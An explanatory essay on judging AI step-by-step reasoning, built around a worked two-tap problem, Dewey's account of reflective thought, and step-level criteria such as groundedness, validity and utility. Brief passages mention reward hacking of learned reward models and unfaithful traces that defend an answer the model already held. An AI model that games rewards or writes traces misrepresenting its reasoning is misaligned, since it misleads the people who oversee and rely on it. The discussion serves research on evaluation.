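# Judging the Quality of AI Step-by-Step Reasoning

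## Answers, written steps and the process behind them

AI language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Researchers evaluate how good those steps are. It is often easy to check an answer against a known result, but harder to tell whether the model reached it by reasoning that is both defensible and revisable. Reasoning is defensible if its steps can be supported with reasons when someone challenges them. It is revisable if it changes when there is a good reason to change, and only then.

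### How a model writes its way to an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model runs all the text so far through its network once and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the end, then the cycle repeats with the longer text. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that the extra token is the only difference between one cycle and the next.

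Writing steps down helps a model because one run through its network allows only a limited number of operations in sequence, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes solving a hard problem as choosing each move in light of the one before and stopping only when the goal is reached, which can take more moves than a single run allows. Written steps get round this limit because the model can record a partial result and compute the next one from it. The paper cites a mathematical result that an idealised transformer (the network design behind most language models) that may write t tokens can imitate any t-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, says that answering in a single pass leaves "no scratch work,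 no checking, no changing approach halfway through".

The text between the question and the final answer is the trace, or chain of thought. To judge a trace in detail, evaluators split it into steps. They can do this by sentence or paragraph, but Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that layout depends on the examples a model was trained on, so the size of a "step" varies. Some researchers therefore use another language model to split the trace.

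Traces began as a prompting technique. In 2022 Wei and colleagues popularised chain-of-thought prompts, which get a model to write step-by-step solutions, and Kojima and colleagues found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could do the same. Another 2022 method, STaR, had a model generate traces, kept those that ended in a right answer, and trained the model on them. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* and treat today's reasoning models as the same idea on a much larger scale. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of how it built its own in January 2025.

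### Training on right answers

DeepSeek's recipe shows what such training rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. For each question the model wrote 16 complete attempts. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code the model had written against test cases, and gave a reward for correctness. A second reward went to attempts that put the trace and the answer between the required markers. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

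advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and all 16 keep to the format. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The content of the trace does not affect the score, so training reinforces a false step in an attempt that reaches the right answer as much as a true one.

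DeepSeek chose this approach partly because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It had also found that learned reward models, including those that score individual steps, are vulnerable to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task well. Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became far more frequent in them.

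*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparing answers as "simple but brittle", since a model may solve a problem correctly but lose the reward by formatting the answer differently. The method remains common. Puduppully and colleagues find the same reliance on outcomes in the published recipe for another Chinese model, Kimi K1.5.

Many users never see the trace that this training produces. When OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it said it would show a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and a wish to avoid training the raw trace for good behaviour so that staff could monitor it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a later developer guide, keeps to that policy. Anthropic also returns only a summary, written by a different model, and its newer models omit even that unless the developer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking*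 likewise describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw output. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, shows the full text. A summary can hide flaws that someone judging the reasoning needs to see.

### One problem, four traces, three things to judge

A school problem illustrates the distinctions. Tap A fills a 120-litre tank in 6 hours, and tap B fills it in 3. How long do they take to fill it together? The four traces below all end with the answer 2 hours.

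- Trace 1: Tap A gives 120 ÷ 6 = 20 litres an hour. Tap B gives 120 ÷ 3 = 40 litres an hour. Together they give 60 litres an hour. 120 ÷ 60 = 2 hours.
- Trace 2: Tap A gives 30 litres an hour. Tap B gives 30 litres an hour. Together they give 60 litres an hour. 120 ÷ 60 = 2 hours.
- Trace 3: Perhaps the time is the average of 6 and 3, which is 4.5 hours. But tap B alone needs only 3 hours, so both together cannot need more. Averaging is the wrong method. The taps give 20 and 40 litres an hour, 60 together, and 120 ÷ 60 = 2 hours.
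- Trace 4: The same as Trace 1, followed by "Wait, let me double-check. Yes."

Every trace reaches the right final answer, but the written arguments differ in quality. Trace 1 supports its answer. Trace 2 gets both rates wrong, one too high by 10 and the other too low by 10, and the errors cancel. In Trace 3, the model drops its first idea because a fact in the question rules it out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) allows a trace to try an approach and discard it, so this detour would not count as an error. Had the model flatly asserted that the taps take 4.5 hours, that false claim would count as an error even though a later step withdrew it. Trace 4 adds a reflection marker, a phrase that announces reconsideration, but recalculates nothing, so it gives a reader no more reason to believe the answer than Trace 1 does.

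A summary saying that the model "worked out the two filling rates and added them" would fit Trace 1 and Trace 2 equally well.

The computation is what the network did as it produced the text, as distinct from the answer and the argument. None of the four traces is enough to establish what that computation was. Two-tap puzzles are common in school textbooks, and a model trained on many of them might have "2 hours" ready from the start and write the rates only because solutions usually contain them. The text would still read exactly like Trace 1. Puduppully and colleagues also note that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network. The text does affect the computation, since every written token feeds into the runs that follow, but only experiments can show how far the answer depends on the written steps.

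Nwadike and colleagues distinguish valid traces from faithful ones. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach the answer. A trace can have either property without the other.

Sometimes a reader can see that the written reasoning does not lead to the answer. For *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), researchers gave models counting tasks and read all 697 traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the model's answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In some of these traces the model described the task without doing any arithmetic, and in others it endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began.

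### What a right answer leaves open

Outcome evaluation scores only whether the final answer is right, so it would give the four tap traces the same score. Process evaluation scores the steps, or the way the model produced the answer, regardless of whether the answer is right. According to *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), outcome evaluation is still the dominant way to rank models. It takes few resources, is objective, and measures something people care about.

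The problem is that a model can reach the same score in many ways. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) lists several: a general idea that would carry over to other problems, a memorised pattern, a brittle rule of thumb, a long search, or picking the best of many attempts. OpenAI's own figures for o1 show how much the last of these can contribute. On the 2024 AIME, the same model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The higher scores came from having more candidates and a way of choosing between them, so they are little evidence that any single line of reasoning had improved.

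Wrong steps matter even when the answer is right, partly because the same error can produce a wrong answer to the next problem. Suppose that tap A becomes a drain, which empties a full tank in 6 hours, while tap B still fills it in 3. With the correct rates, the tank gains 40 − 20 = 20 litres an hour and fills in 6 hours. With the rates in Trace 2, it gains 30 − 30 = 0 and never fills. The error was also present in the original problem but did not affect the answer. Kim and Kim propose testing models with controlled changes like this. Some changes should make no difference to the method, such as turning the taps into pumps, and some should, such as turning one into a drain. A model that has grasped the relation between rates and times will change its method only when it should. As they point out, high marks for the steps of a single trace do not establish this either, because good steps on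 one problem do not show what the model would do if the evidence changed.

A correct answer to a familiar problem is especially weak evidence of sound reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The fourth question may still require reasoning, whereas the 10,001st may require little more than completing a known pattern. Yeadon and colleagues note that a model can also reach a right answer without a sound argument through a lucky guess or through errors that cancel, as in Trace 2. How often this happens depends heavily on the task and the model. Puduppully and colleagues found invalid traces behind 31.6% of small models' correct answers to the hardest problems in a synthetic test.

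Some tasks, usually mathematical proofs, have no final answer to compare, because the statement to be proved is known in advance and only the argument can be judged. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid or inconsistent proofs, and often passed other faulty proofs as correct. They trained a second model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw received 0. Human experts gave the resulting system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Training can therefore reward the quality of an argument directly, at least in mathematics, where experts largely agree on what counts as a gap in a proof.

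A wrong answer shows that a model failed but not where, which makes the failure harder to fix. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, compares each derivation with the intermediate results that a correct solution passes through. When the four weakest models answered wrongly, their derivations still contained 46% to 59% of those results, and up to a quarter of the wrong answers came after the model had reached all of them. A model that makes a mistake in the last step needs a different fix from one that misunderstood the problem. The derivations were also informative for the five best models, whose final-answer scores were too close to separate most of them, at 0.94 to 0.98 even on the advanced problems.

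### The case for judging answers alone

Some people think traces don't deserve this attention, because what users need from a model is reliable answers and the text it writes on the way is a means to that end. Kambhampati and colleagues, who develop this view most fully, argue that trust should come from the user or a separate program checking the solution, not from reading the trace. The tap problem shows why this view is appealing. In 2 hours tap A delivers 40 litres and tap B delivers 80, which makes 120, so we can tell that the answer is right without reading a trace.

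Reading traces can mislead people. In one experiment, people who saw a trace or a summary beside the answer were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone. Making traces readable may also reduce a model's performance. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, and when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

For a single question with a cheap and reliable check, this view seems to me hard to fault.

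It is weaker where the check is missing, or where a user also needs grounds for trusting the next answer. Proofs also show that the two camps are closer than they look, because the solution is itself an argument and checking it means checking its steps. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this, but deny that the text a model writes before its solution reliably shows the computation. High marks for the steps of Trace 1 would not disprove that claim.

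## What reflective thinking requires

Before judging whether a model's reasoning is defensible and revisable, we need to specify what a reasoner must do to meet that standard. For human thinkers, the usual starting point is *How We Think*, a book the American philosopher John Dewey wrote for teachers. Dewey (1910) defined reflective thought as "active, persistent, and careful consideration" of a belief, including the grounds that support it and what else would follow from it. Most of our thinking falls short of that. We daydream, and we hold many beliefs that we picked up from other people without asking what supports them.

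Dewey illustrates the difference with Columbus, who, as he tells it, doubted that the earth was flat when everyone else took it for granted. Educated Europeans had known for centuries that the earth is round, but Dewey's point doesn't depend on the history. He argues that even if Columbus had been wrong, his belief would have been of a different sort from the one he opposed, because he had reached it by a different method. Process evaluation likewise judges how a trace reaches its answer, separately from whether the answer is correct.

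### Dewey's five steps

Reflection begins with a difficulty. Dewey describes a traveller who comes to a fork in an unfamiliar road and must either trust to luck or look for evidence, perhaps by climbing a tree or trying each road a little way. A possible way out of a difficulty usually comes to mind, and the easiest way to end the discomfort is to accept it at once. For Dewey, the main difference between good and bad thinking is that the good thinker tolerates the doubt for longer and uses the time to look for facts that would support or refute the idea.

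In a later chapter of *How We Think*, Dewey breaks the process into five steps. One of his examples comes from a student who took a ferry across a river every day and wondered why a long white pole with a gilded ball at its tip stuck out from the upper deck.

1. A felt difficulty. The student took the pole for a flagpole, but something did not fit.
2. Locating and defining the difficulty. The pole was nearly horizontal and had no cord or pulley, and the boat had two other staffs for flags.
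3. Suggesting possible solutions. The pole might be an ornament, part of a wireless telegraph, or a pointer to show the pilot which way the boat was heading.
4. Reasoning out what each suggestion implies. A wireless terminal would belong on the highest part of the boat, and tugboats, which also carried such poles, would hardly need one.
5. Further observation or experiment, ending in belief or disbelief. The pole was lower than the pilot house and its tip rose above its base, so the pilot could see it easily. The student concluded that it was a pointer.

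In another example, a student saw soap bubbles form outside the rims of hot tumblers that stood mouth down on a plate, and guessed that cold air had got in and was expanding in the warm glass. The student shook some tumblers to trap cold air in them and held others mouth down to keep it out. Bubbles appeared outside all the tumblers with cold air in them and none of the others. The test was useful because it could have shown that the guess was wrong.

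Dewey gives most weight to the second step, because without it the suggestions that follow are more or less random. A doctor who sees signs of a particular disease at a glance has to resist settling on it until the examination is complete. Dewey calls this suspended judgment, and he thinks it depends partly on having rival explanations in mind.

Dewey rewrote the book extensively in 1933 and settled on "reflective" rather than "critical" as his word for the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking*. He also renamed the steps "phases". The encyclopedia's *Critical Thinking* explains that this word removed any hint of a fixed order. A suggestion could now come before the thinker had worked out what the problem was. In the last phase, the thinker could test an idea by "overt or imaginative action". Allowing imagined tests matters for language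 models, since a model that has only text to work with cannot test an idea by physical action.

The encyclopedia also criticises Dewey for making every inquiry end in acceptance or rejection, without the option of deciding that the evidence is insufficient. This criticism applies more to his list of steps than to the chapter around it. *How We Think* allows that a decision may have to wait "perhaps for a lifetime", and lays down "no cast-iron rules" about how far to carry each step. Dewey thought it equally foolish to take too much trouble over a small question and too little over a large one.

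### Monitoring, looking back and uncertain questions

Dewey wrote little about how thinkers keep track of their own thinking. In the 1970s the psychologist John Flavell introduced the term metacognition for what people know about their own thinking and how they monitor it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, turned this into a model with two levels. The object level does the work, such as learning a list of words, while the meta-level keeps a current picture of how the work is going. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level, and control passes information back to start, continue or stop an activity. Monitoring can exist without control, which Nelson and Narens compare to a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it.

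People monitor themselves badly even when they are trying. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, but recalled 49% on the test. Nelson and Narens therefore treat what people report about their own minds as data to explain, much as someone who studies telescopes might measure a lens's distortions instead of assuming it has none. A reader can treat a model's trace the same way.

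The distinction between monitoring and control helps explain how Traces 3 and 4 of the tap problem differ. In Trace 3 the model writes that the average cannot be right and then switches to another method, so the trace contains both a judgment of the work and a change to it. In Trace 4 the model writes "Wait", but the trace contains no check of the work. The model then continues without changing anything, which alone is not a fault, since continuing is also a form of control and a good check will often find no mistake.

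In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya advised students to look back once they had a solution and ask whether they could check the result, check the argument, and reach the result by a different route. According to *Problem Solving via Polya*, a summary on an online forum, he also recommended starting with the weakest point of the argument and varying the review to avoid repeating the same mistake.

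Trace 2 shows why these are separate questions. If the model checks its result with its wrong rates of 30 litres an hour, each tap delivers 60 litres in 2 hours, making 120 in total, so the answer appears correct. A different method also gives 2 hours, because tap A fills a sixth of the tank in an hour and tap B a third, which together make half. Only someone who goes back to the argument and works out how long tap A would take at 30 litres an hour will find the error. It would take 4 hours, not the 6 given in the question.

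Problems like this have one right answer, but many questions people ask a model do not. The psychologists Patricia King and Karen Kitchener studied how people reason about questions that experts dispute, such as whether chemicals added to food are safe. In *Developing Reflective Judgment* (1994), they describe seven stages. In the first three, people think that knowledge is certain and comes from authorities or direct experience. In the middle two, they accept some uncertainty but tend to treat the choice between views as a personal matter. Only people in the last two stages defend a conclusion as the most reasonable one given the current evidence and expect to reconsider it if the evidence changes. A model could write faultless solutions to tap problems without showing which of these attitudes its answers to a disputed question would reflect.

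### A standard in two halves

These accounts support a working standard with six requirements. Three make reasoning defensible. The reasoner states the problem, or at least works on the one posed, gives grounds for each claim that needs them, and considers any serious alternatives. The other three make reasoning revisable. The reasoner tests what would follow from an idea, changes course when there is a reason to, and stops for a reason. Stephen Toulmin analyzed in more detail how grounds support a claim, but Dewey's definition already includes the basic requirement to give them.

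The four tap traces come out as follows.

| Requirement | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the problem | Uses all its figures | Uses only the 120 litres | Uses all its figures | Uses all its figures |
| Gives grounds | Yes | No, both rates are false | Mostly; the rates are right but appear without working | Yes |
| Considers alternatives | No | No | Yes, the average | No |
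| Tests consequences | No | No | Yes, for the average | Mentions a check but shows none |
| Changes for a reason | No change | No change | Yes | No change |
| Stops for a reason | Has the time asked for | Has the time asked for | Has the time asked for | Has it, then adds "Yes" |

A "no" in this table is not always a fault. Trace 1 does as much as the problem needs, because two-tap problems have a standard method and a pupil who used it without considering any other would have done nothing wrong.

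Whatever went on inside the network, the written text settles whether a trace takes up the right problem and whether its grounds hold.

We can learn less from the text about whether a model considered alternatives and ran tests. Trace 3 contains an alternative and a good reason for dropping it. But a model could have picked up this pattern from textbooks too, and written those lines after it had already chosen the right method. A model might also rule out an alternative without writing it down.

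The text of a trace gives the least evidence about changing and stopping. Being revisable depends partly on what a reasoner would have done in different circumstances, and a trace that runs smoothly from start to finish contains no evidence of that. To find out, someone has to give the model a good reason to change and see what happens, for instance by pointing out to the model that wrote Trace 2 that tap A needs 6 hours. They should also try a bad reason, such as a confident remark that the answer is the average. A model that changes its reasoning in response to both is changeable but not revisable. All four traces stop once they have a time in hours, which is a sensible place to stop, but the text doesn't show whether the model stopped because it had the answer.

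### Three objections

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that his colleagues overvalue reflection. In *On Reflection* (2012), he points out that when we step back to examine a belief, we use the same kind of fallible mental process that produced it. If we need to check a belief by reflection before we can trust it, then the verdict of that check is another belief that needs checking, and so on without end. He adds that examining our reasons often makes us more confident without making us more accurate. The 49% recall that Nelson and Narens reported fits this claim well. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, similarly warns that when people reason in a hurry, the ease with which an answer comes can create an illusion that it is correct.

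The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that reflection alone makes a belief trustworthy. It is less of a problem for Dewey, whose process ends with an observation. The student with the tumblers could test the first thought by watching for bubbles and did not need a further thought to certify it. A trace can include a similar check, such as comparing 4.5 hours with a figure in the question (Trace 3) or running a program and reading the output. Kornblith's objection still applies strongly to checks in which a model only rereads its own work. A model that misread the question once may well misread it the same way again, which is why experiments on self-correction take care over where the new information comes from.

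In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for persuading other people and judging their arguments, and they doubt that solitary reasoning is meant for finding the truth. On this view, we should expect people who reason alone to pile up arguments for what they already believe. In a later experiment by Trouche and colleagues (2016), people gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then judged arguments that supposedly came from someone else. One of these was their own, and more than half of those who didn't notice rejected it.

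Dewey lists this bias, the tendency to notice instances that support a favourite belief, among the causes of bad thinking that are common to everyone. He recommended training and suspended judgment, whereas Mercier and Sperber's findings suggest turning to other people, who are much quicker to spot the flaws in our reasoning. Smith (1999), in *Reflection, learning and education*, similarly complains that Dewey never really treated reflection as something people do in dialogue.

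The evidence concerns human beings, and a model has no reputation to defend, but traces show some sign of the same pattern. In the counting tasks described earlier, some models endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began. If a model can write a trace to defend an answer it already had, then good grounds in the trace are not enough, and the other half of the standard, that the conclusion be open to revision, matters more. Mercier and Sperber's work also suggests having someone other than the author criticise the reasoning, which a trace makes possible because another person or model can read it.

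Skilled people often do well without reflecting. A good driver does not weigh up different ways of taking a bend, and stopping to do so would make the driving worse. Smith cites the education researcher Michael Eraut, who observed that there is very little scope for reflection when decisions have to be rapid. Dewey would have agreed, since he thought reflection starts only when something goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists using an algorithm to derive a conclusion from given data as an example of thinking that is not critical. By that test, Trace 1 contains no reflective thinking.

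Nobody should mark reasoning down because the reasoner never ran through the possible challenges beforehand, since it can still be defensible. But a skilled performer does need to notice when the routine no longer applies. Smith quotes Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think at work, on the practitioner who "allows himself to experience surprise" and then thinks again. In the tap problem, the surprise comes when tap A turns into a drain, and a model that still adds 20 and 40 has missed it. An evaluator who counts signs of reflection will therefore often rank worse reasoning above better reasoning. On the original problem, such a count would put Trace 4 above Trace 1.

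### Seeing reflection from the outside

Researchers who study children have faced the same difficulty. Olugbade, Newbold and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Reflective Thinking in Mathematical Problem Solving*, wanted educational games that could detect when a child was thinking and avoid interrupting. They recorded 26 children, aged 6 to 11, solving problems about angles and symmetry by moving their arms and bodies. To label the videos, they needed a rule for recognising reflective thinking. Dewey's account didn't provide one, because it describes something that happens inside a person.

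They reasoned that a right answer could not show that a child had reflected, because the child might already know the problem or guess. A wrong answer did not rule reflection out either. They suggest that a fault somewhere in the process can leave a reflective thinker confused or wrongly confident. They think this goes against Dewey, who on their reading implied that reflection always ends in a settled and correct solution. The 1910 edition doesn't support that reading, as the remark about Columbus shows. Their suggestion is still useful, though they offer it as a supposition rather than a finding, because a reasoner can do everything Dewey asked and end up sure of something false.

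They settled on the rule that the learner "takes time to consider a problem or its solutions". Two of the researchers, who had been present at the sessions, watched 120 recordings without sound and marked the periods that met this rule. They noted cues such as a squint, a finger to the mouth, or a look at the ceiling. A neural network then learned to identify the reflective episodes from sensor data on the children's movements. Its average F1 score was 0.79, where 1 means finding every episode with no false alarms. The score fell to 0.64 for segments as short as four seconds.

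These figures measure how well the network agreed with the two observers. If the observers thought a child staring at the ceiling was reflecting when the child was daydreaming, a network that agreed with them perfectly would make the same mistake. Evaluators of traces run a similar risk when they treat length as a sign of thought, or a word such as "wait" as a sign of reconsideration. Their risk may be greater because the text comes from a model whose training rewarded right answers and, in R1-Zero's case, made both long traces and the word "wait" more common.

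Reflective thinking is hard to grade from a finished piece of reasoning. In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues had human coders grade school essays on six skills, such as evaluating evidence and using counterarguments. The researchers had to drop information seeking, which was in their original scheme, because they had only the completed essays. Agreement was also hard to reach. The usual threshold on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, is 0.8. The researchers settled for 0.6, and their first group of coders, four doctoral students, needed two rounds to reach it. A trace is more like a record of work in progress than an essay is, but anyone grading it for reflective qualities should expect similar disagreements, particularly over whether the writer has weighed the evidence or only mentioned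 it.

### A program modelled on Dewey

Another approach is to build reflective thinking into the way a model works. In *From Chaos to Order*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe Atomic Reasoner, a system that directs an existing language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, without further training. They read the sample traces that OpenAI had published for o1 and saw three patterns: breaking the problem into parts, organising the given information, and forming and checking hypotheses. From these they drew up a short list of permitted actions. The model can discover, retrieve or summarise premises, and it can generate or verify hypotheses.

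At each point the model chooses and carries out an action, and the system stores the result in a tree. When a line of reasoning ends, the model can go back to an earlier point and start a new branch. It must verify each hypothesis promptly after proposing it and replace it if it is flawed. The process ends when the model reaches a solution or the tree reaches its size limit. Liu and colleagues report better results on several reasoning benchmarks, especially on logic puzzles written in words, and say the design is consistent with Dewey's account of thought.

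The resemblance is partial. Discovering premises is something like defining the difficulty, generating a hypothesis corresponds to Dewey's suggestion, and verifying it corresponds to his test. The split between choosing an action and carrying it out also roughly matches Nelson and Narens's two levels, though the same model does both. But nothing corresponds to the felt difficulty at the start, because the system works on any problem it receives, whether or not anything about it is puzzling. A branch that ends because the tree is full has not stopped for a reason in Dewey's sense. Dewey also wanted the thinker to consider several rival ideas before settling on one, while prompt verification pushes the model to deal with each hypothesis as it comes, even if other branches may follow.

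Even a perfect match would prove little about the quality of the reasoning, because the designers chose the actions that the output contains. A passage is labeled "verification" because the system asked for one at that point, so even the last line of Trace 4 could receive that label. Better benchmark scores are evidence that the arrangement helps the model reach right answers, but they don't show which part of it helps or whether the verifications caught any errors. A more direct test would be to plant a false hypothesis in the tree, such as the 4.5 hours, and count how often verification removes it. The test would also need to count how often verification keeps a true hypothesis, since otherwise a verifier that rejected everything would pass.

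## Standards for a single reasoning step

To remove bad steps, a verifier needs a rule for identifying them, and a step can be bad in more than one way. Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers used overlapping criteria and sorted these into four categories.

- Groundedness: the step is true to the question and to any evidence supplied with it.
- Validity: the step follows from what precedes it and contains no logical or calculating error.
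- Coherence: earlier text has already stated everything the step relies on.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct answer.

Lee and Hockenmaier called this criterion "groundedness" in the first version of their survey, from February 2025, but had renamed it "factuality" by the time they published the survey that November. The older name suits the tap problem better. The tank is imaginary, so a step that has tap A filling it in 4 hours is wrong only because the question gives 6.

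A step can meet any of these standards and fail another.

| Step | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Tap A fills the tank in 4 hours, so it gives 120 ÷ 4 = 30 litres an hour" | Validity | Groundedness |
| "Tap A fills the tank in 6 hours, so it gives 120 ÷ 6 = 30 litres an hour" | Groundedness | Validity |
| "Together they give 60 litres an hour", as the first line of a trace | Validity | Coherence |
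| "Together they give 20 + 40 = 80 litres an hour", after a line on each tap | Coherence | Validity |
| "In 12 hours tap A alone would deliver 240 litres", after a line giving its rate | Validity | Utility |
| "Tap B gives 120 ÷ 3 = 30 litres an hour", after the same false rate for tap A | Utility | Validity |

The first two steps give the same wrong rate, one because the model misread the question and the other because it divided incorrectly. In Trace 2 the model wrote only "Tap A gives 30 litres an hour", so a reader can see that the step is wrong but not which mistake caused it.

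People who judge steps by hand have to separate factual errors from logical ones. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, told annotators to assume that every stated fact was true while they judged the logic. One of their examples gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as valid because it follows from the two figures.

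Many researchers treat coherence as part of validity, since both depend on the earlier steps. The third line of the table shows the difference. The combined rate of 60 follows from the question, but the trace leaves out the sums a reader would need to do to confirm it. How much a writer may leave out depends on the reader, and even human annotators disagree about it.

In the last line, the false rate for tap B is more useful than the true one because the model has already made an error with tap A. Once it has given tap A 30 litres an hour, the true rate for tap B would bring the total to 70 and the answer to about 1.7 hours. The false rate brings the total back to 60.

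### Two readings of validity and two of utility

Some researchers define validity as entailment, meaning that a step must follow from the text before it. A looser version requires only that the step not contradict that text. Others, especially in mathematics, define validity as correctness and look for accurate calculations and right conclusions. Nwadike and colleagues give examples of how to test correctness in different fields, such as checking arithmetic or rerunning a model's commands when it has used software tools.

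The readings give the same result for most steps but can differ on steps that follow a mistake. Suppose a trace gives tap A a rate of 30 litres an hour and tap B a rate of 40, at least one of which is wrong, and then adds them to get 70. The sum follows from the two stated rates, but 70 is not the taps' actual combined rate. Lee and Hockenmaier describe later work that calls this an accumulated error, meaning a sound inference from a bad premise, and distinguishes it from a direct error, which is a bad inference from good premises. Jacovi and colleagues leave the validity of a step undefined if it comes after a logical mistake.

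Guesses also fail a strict entailment standard. "Perhaps the time is the average of 6 and 3", from Trace 3, does not follow from anything in the question, but it passes the looser test because a tentative suggestion contradicts nothing. An evaluator who required strict entailment at every step would penalise the suggestions that Dewey thought essential to reflection.

Utility can mean progress along a known solution. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. A step counts as progress if it belongs to this solution. This measure can miss useful steps from other solutions. A player who starts with 7 − 6 = 1 can go on to 1 + 5 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24, but the first step wouldn't count as progress because it isn't in the known solution.

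Utility can also mean the probability of reaching the right answer from a given point. To estimate it, researchers have a model continue from the step several times and count how often it succeeds. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations and, in one version, labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. This method is practical on a large scale because it needs only the final answer, not a reference solution. But the estimate depends on which model continues from the step, because a capable model may recover from an incorrect step and a weak model may fail even when the step is correct.

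### What other papers call these standards

Papers on reasoning use some of the same terms in different ways, and "faithfulness" is the most confusing. In summarisation research, it means agreement with the source. Papers on reasoning often extend this to agreement with the question and the earlier steps, which includes both groundedness and validity. Other papers use it for whether a trace accurately represents what produced the answer, the only sense used here. *FACT-E* (2026) adds "intra-chain faithfulness", which means whether each step genuinely depends on the ones before it.

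"Hallucination" usually covers both nonsense and claims that the source does not support, so it can refer to a failure of groundedness, validity or coherence. Some authors use it only for failures of groundedness. "Factuality" usually means agreement with reliable sources. In the first version of their paper, Lee and Hockenmaier objected that this definition leaves out agreement with the question, such as using the numbers given in a maths problem, but they later adopted the term. Scores for "informativeness" and penalties for "redundancy" mostly measure utility.

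### Measuring how much a step helps

Conditional V-information is a way to measure utility without generating continuations. Researchers train two models to predict the answer. One receives only the question, and the other also receives the text under evaluation, which may be one step or a whole trace. The score compares their predictions:

V-information = log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

Here q is the question, t is the text and a is the answer. The first term is the log probability that the second model gives the answer from the question and the text. The other term is the log probability that the first model gives the answer from the question alone.

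Suppose the model given only the tap question assigns "2 hours" a probability of 0.2, and the model also given the two correct rates assigns it 0.8. The score is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.2 = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the added text had lowered the probability to 0.1, the score would have been −1 bit.

The V stands for the family of models allowed to make the prediction. The choice of family matters because a predictor with unlimited computing power could work out the answer from the tap question alone, so no step would add anything. V-information measures what a step adds for a predictor with limited abilities.

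The formula does not measure whether a step is true. The two false rates in Trace 2 also add up to 60, so they could raise the probability of "2 hours" to 0.8 and score the same 2 bits. The sentence "The answer is 2 hours" might raise it to 0.99 and score 2.3 bits, although it explains nothing.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. It compared human-written lists of relevant facts (he is a person, and people can ride horses) with a bare statement of the answer. The facts scored 0.121 on the plain measure, and the bare answer scored 0.673.

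Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) had already tried to fix this in *REV* by changing the point of comparison. Their first model receives a sentence that merges the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator," instead of the question alone. An explanation is then scored only on what it adds to that sentence. Jiang and colleagues argue that the sentence may reveal the answer so completely that a good explanation has nothing left to add. In their test, REV scored the facts at −0.038 and the bare answer at 0.147.

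The paper's method first uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer. It then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and trains the predictor to ignore whatever changes between versions. With this method, the facts scored higher, at 0.115 to 0.038. It also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges.

These corrections address explanations that repeat the answer but do not detect false explanations. Chen and colleagues point out that an explanation of a wrong answer can earn a positive score if it supports that answer with new information, and they recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

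### Whether an evaluator for one standard works for another

Researchers often use the same evaluator for several standards. Lee and Hockenmaier looked at published benchmark results and found that an evaluator's skill at judging groundedness does not carry over to judging validity.

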